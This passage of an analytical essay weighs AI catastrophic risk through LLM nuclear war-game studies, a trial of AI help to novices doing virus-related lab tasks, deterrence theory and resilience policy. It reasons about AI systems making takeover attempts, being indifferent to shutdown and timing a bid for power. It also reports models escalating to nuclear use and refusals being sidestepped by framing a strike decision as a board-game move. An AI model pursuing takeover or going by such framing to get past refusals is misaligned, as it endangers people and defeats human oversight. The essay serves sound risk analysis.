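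The game's rules strongly influenced these results. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, so the rules penalized restraint. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on GreaterWrong, focuses on another rule, which gave a nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one. These accidents happened 46 times and could only escalate, whereas in a real crisis an accident can also prevent escalation, for example when an order fails to arrive. Two of the three strategic wars resulted from these accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less drastic.

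Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios are artificial and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. No people played the same game for comparison. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about language models, not about human decisions. They find the escalation unsurprising because the classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires opponents to believe it. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a model that learned strategy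 from these exaggerations could give bad advice to a government that is actually deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

In a larger experiment, models chose nuclear options much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, each with a single multiple-choice decision and no points for territory. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and actual use never exceeded 1.9%.

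The gap between 1.9% and 95% exists partly because Jensen and colleagues counted decisions, while Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would include it. A model that rarely chooses nuclear use in any single decision can therefore still be dangerous over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, differences between the models and scenarios, and the way one nuclear strike provokes another.

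The models' advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the answer choices in random order, all five responses agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possibility. The presentation can also determine whether a model answers at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but made the decision when it was a move in a board game. Payne's games may therefore exaggerate what a model would recommend to a minister who asked it directly, but an official could also try to get around a refusal by presenting the question as a game.

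These experiments give reason to doubt that an AI system with human-level judgement would also have the caution that Tertrais credits with keeping the peace, though they do not show that AI systems are more reckless than presidents.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the laboratory trial

Some human groups have little caution either. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader predicted an apocalypse, spent years trying to develop biological and chemical weapons. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had money and trained scientists, but its repeated failures greatly limited the harm. This is the best historical case for the idea that incompetence protects people, though only when the attackers are the incompetent ones.

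Making failed attempts cheaper might not have helped Aum very much, because it could already afford to fail and its early failures did not lead the police to stop it. Correct advice about why an attempt had failed would have been far more dangerous than advice that only made planning cheaper. For a poorer group that could never hire a scientist, cheap expertise could make an attempt possible, provided that the expertise works in practice.

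Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that condition in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble stages in building a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

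Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. The AI users asked for their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

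The trial supports the sceptic, but it was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and superforecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI users also got further through the intermediate steps. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

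An increase of that size could matter if the risk repeats. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack rose by the same factor, from 0.5% to 0.7%, the chance of at least one within fifty years would rise from 22% to 30%. A catastrophic attack requires much more than success at one laboratory task, so the real effect could be much smaller. It could also be larger with newer models or with users who, like Aum's scientists, are not novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

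### Attackers who would share the ruin

Deterrence is the oldest reply to fears of ruin. A government that would perish in a war has a very good reason not to start one. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes the theory of the "nuclear revolution", in which nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. The political scientist John Mearsheimer calls them "the ultimate deterrent". Scholars disagree about this, but the basic reasoning is strong.

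Deterrence works by influencing decisions, so it doesn't prevent accidents. It also weakens as the attacker's alternative to escalating gets worse. Suppose a ruler regards nuclear war as a loss of 100 and expects to remain in power if he does nothing. Then even a small risk of war isn't worth taking. If he instead expects a defeat that he regards as a loss of 80, escalating is better on average whenever it gives him more than a 20% chance of avoiding both defeat and war. GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline fits this pattern, though only points were at stake.

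Deterrence does not work against an actor that fears no loss. A sect that welcomes the apocalypse is one example. An AI system might be another, because it has no body or family to threaten, and nobody can be confident that it would mind being switched off. Even an AI that wants to keep running may not be deterred if it expects its developer to replace it soon anyway.

### Whether a failed attempt would warn people

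A failed bid for power by an AI system might put everyone on guard. If people respond by shutting the system down and restricting others like it, the AI has only one chance and largely loses the advantage of needing to succeed only once. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did lead OpenAI to pause some of its training. An AI with long-term aims would have reason to wait until it was likely to win. Waiting would give people more time to discover those aims, but the first visible attempt could then be a strong one.

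An AI that does not fear loss has no such reason to wait. Its failures still provide a warning, because the value of a warning depends on how people react, not on what the AI wants. Suppose fifty AI systems each make one attempt with a 2% chance of success. If nobody reacts to the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If people respond to each failure by halving the next system's chance, the total falls to about 4%. This works only if people recognise the failures as takeover attempts. If they mistake one for a software fault, they will repair the fault without guarding against another attempt.

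### AI as a safeguard against accidents

AI could also make catastrophic accidents less likely. Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that simulations could show leaders where escalation tends to run out of control and test their overconfident assumptions before a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists short decision times and high stress among the main features of a nuclear crisis. A system that checks a warning against other data within seconds might relieve both. If such tools halved a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of one within fifty years would fall from 22% to 12%.

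The benefit depends on what authority the system has. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of those decisions. One proposal, from the critique of Payne's accident rule, is to give AI only the power to question or veto an escalation. Such a system could not start a war by itself, but a government that feared a mistaken veto during a real attack might refuse to install it. Jensen and colleagues' finding about repeated questions makes that fear reasonable for now. A safeguard against accidents also would not stop someone who wants the catastrophe.

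### When a probability is too small to use

Another objection, to the third claim, is that arguments from tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. Suppose somebody asserts that a program for forecasting freight rates has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. That is eight deaths on average, which seems reason enough to ban the program. But somebody else can assert that the ban itself has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Neither person has evidence for their probability, and calculating the average number of deaths from it doesn't provide any.

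This is a good objection to invented numbers, but it does not apply to every small number. A yearly risk of 1% is well within the range that people insure against, and at that level the second claim gives a 40% chance of ruin in fifty years without any appeal to astronomical stakes. It is hard to know whether the risk really is 1%. Nuclear accidents have at least a disputed record of near-misses, but there is no comparable record for an AI system seizing power, so someone who puts that risk at 1% a year is relying mainly on argument. The objection applies whether or not the attacker fears loss, although we have less reason to assume that the probability is tiny if the attacker does not.

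### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes this as adapting to effects that nobody can foresee, instead of relying on prediction or trying to prevent all harm. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences across society.

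Several weak defences can stop more dangerous projects than one strong restriction. Suppose a restriction on AI models stops 95% of these projects and lets 5% through. Four separate defences that each stop only 60% let 2.6% through. If somebody leaks the model, the restriction stops nothing, whereas if one of the four defences fails, the other three still let only 6.4% through. But this assumes that the defences fail independently, which they may not if they all rely on the same AI model.

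Resilience can also turn a ruinous loss into an ordinary one. A shipping line that keeps spare cash and an offline copy of its cargo records can lose its whole computer system and still be in business the following month. This restores the condition that both rivals can survive their losses, whether or not the attacker can be deterred. Resilience works less well against losses so large that nobody would be left to organise the recovery. Hospitals can prepare for a bad epidemic, but no preparation would make an all-out nuclear war an ordinary loss. Protection against dangers like that has to come mostly from prevention.

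Resilience requires many more people and organisations to act than nonproliferation does. The essay making the case for resilience treats this as the major objection, and Stephen Downes quotes it in his commentary. A government can restrict AI by regulating a few companies, but to make a country resilient it has to persuade hospitals, ports, banks and volunteer programmers to spend money on disasters that may never happen. The growing backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software suggests that this could be slow, and an attacker who does not mind failing can keep looking for whoever has not yet prepared.
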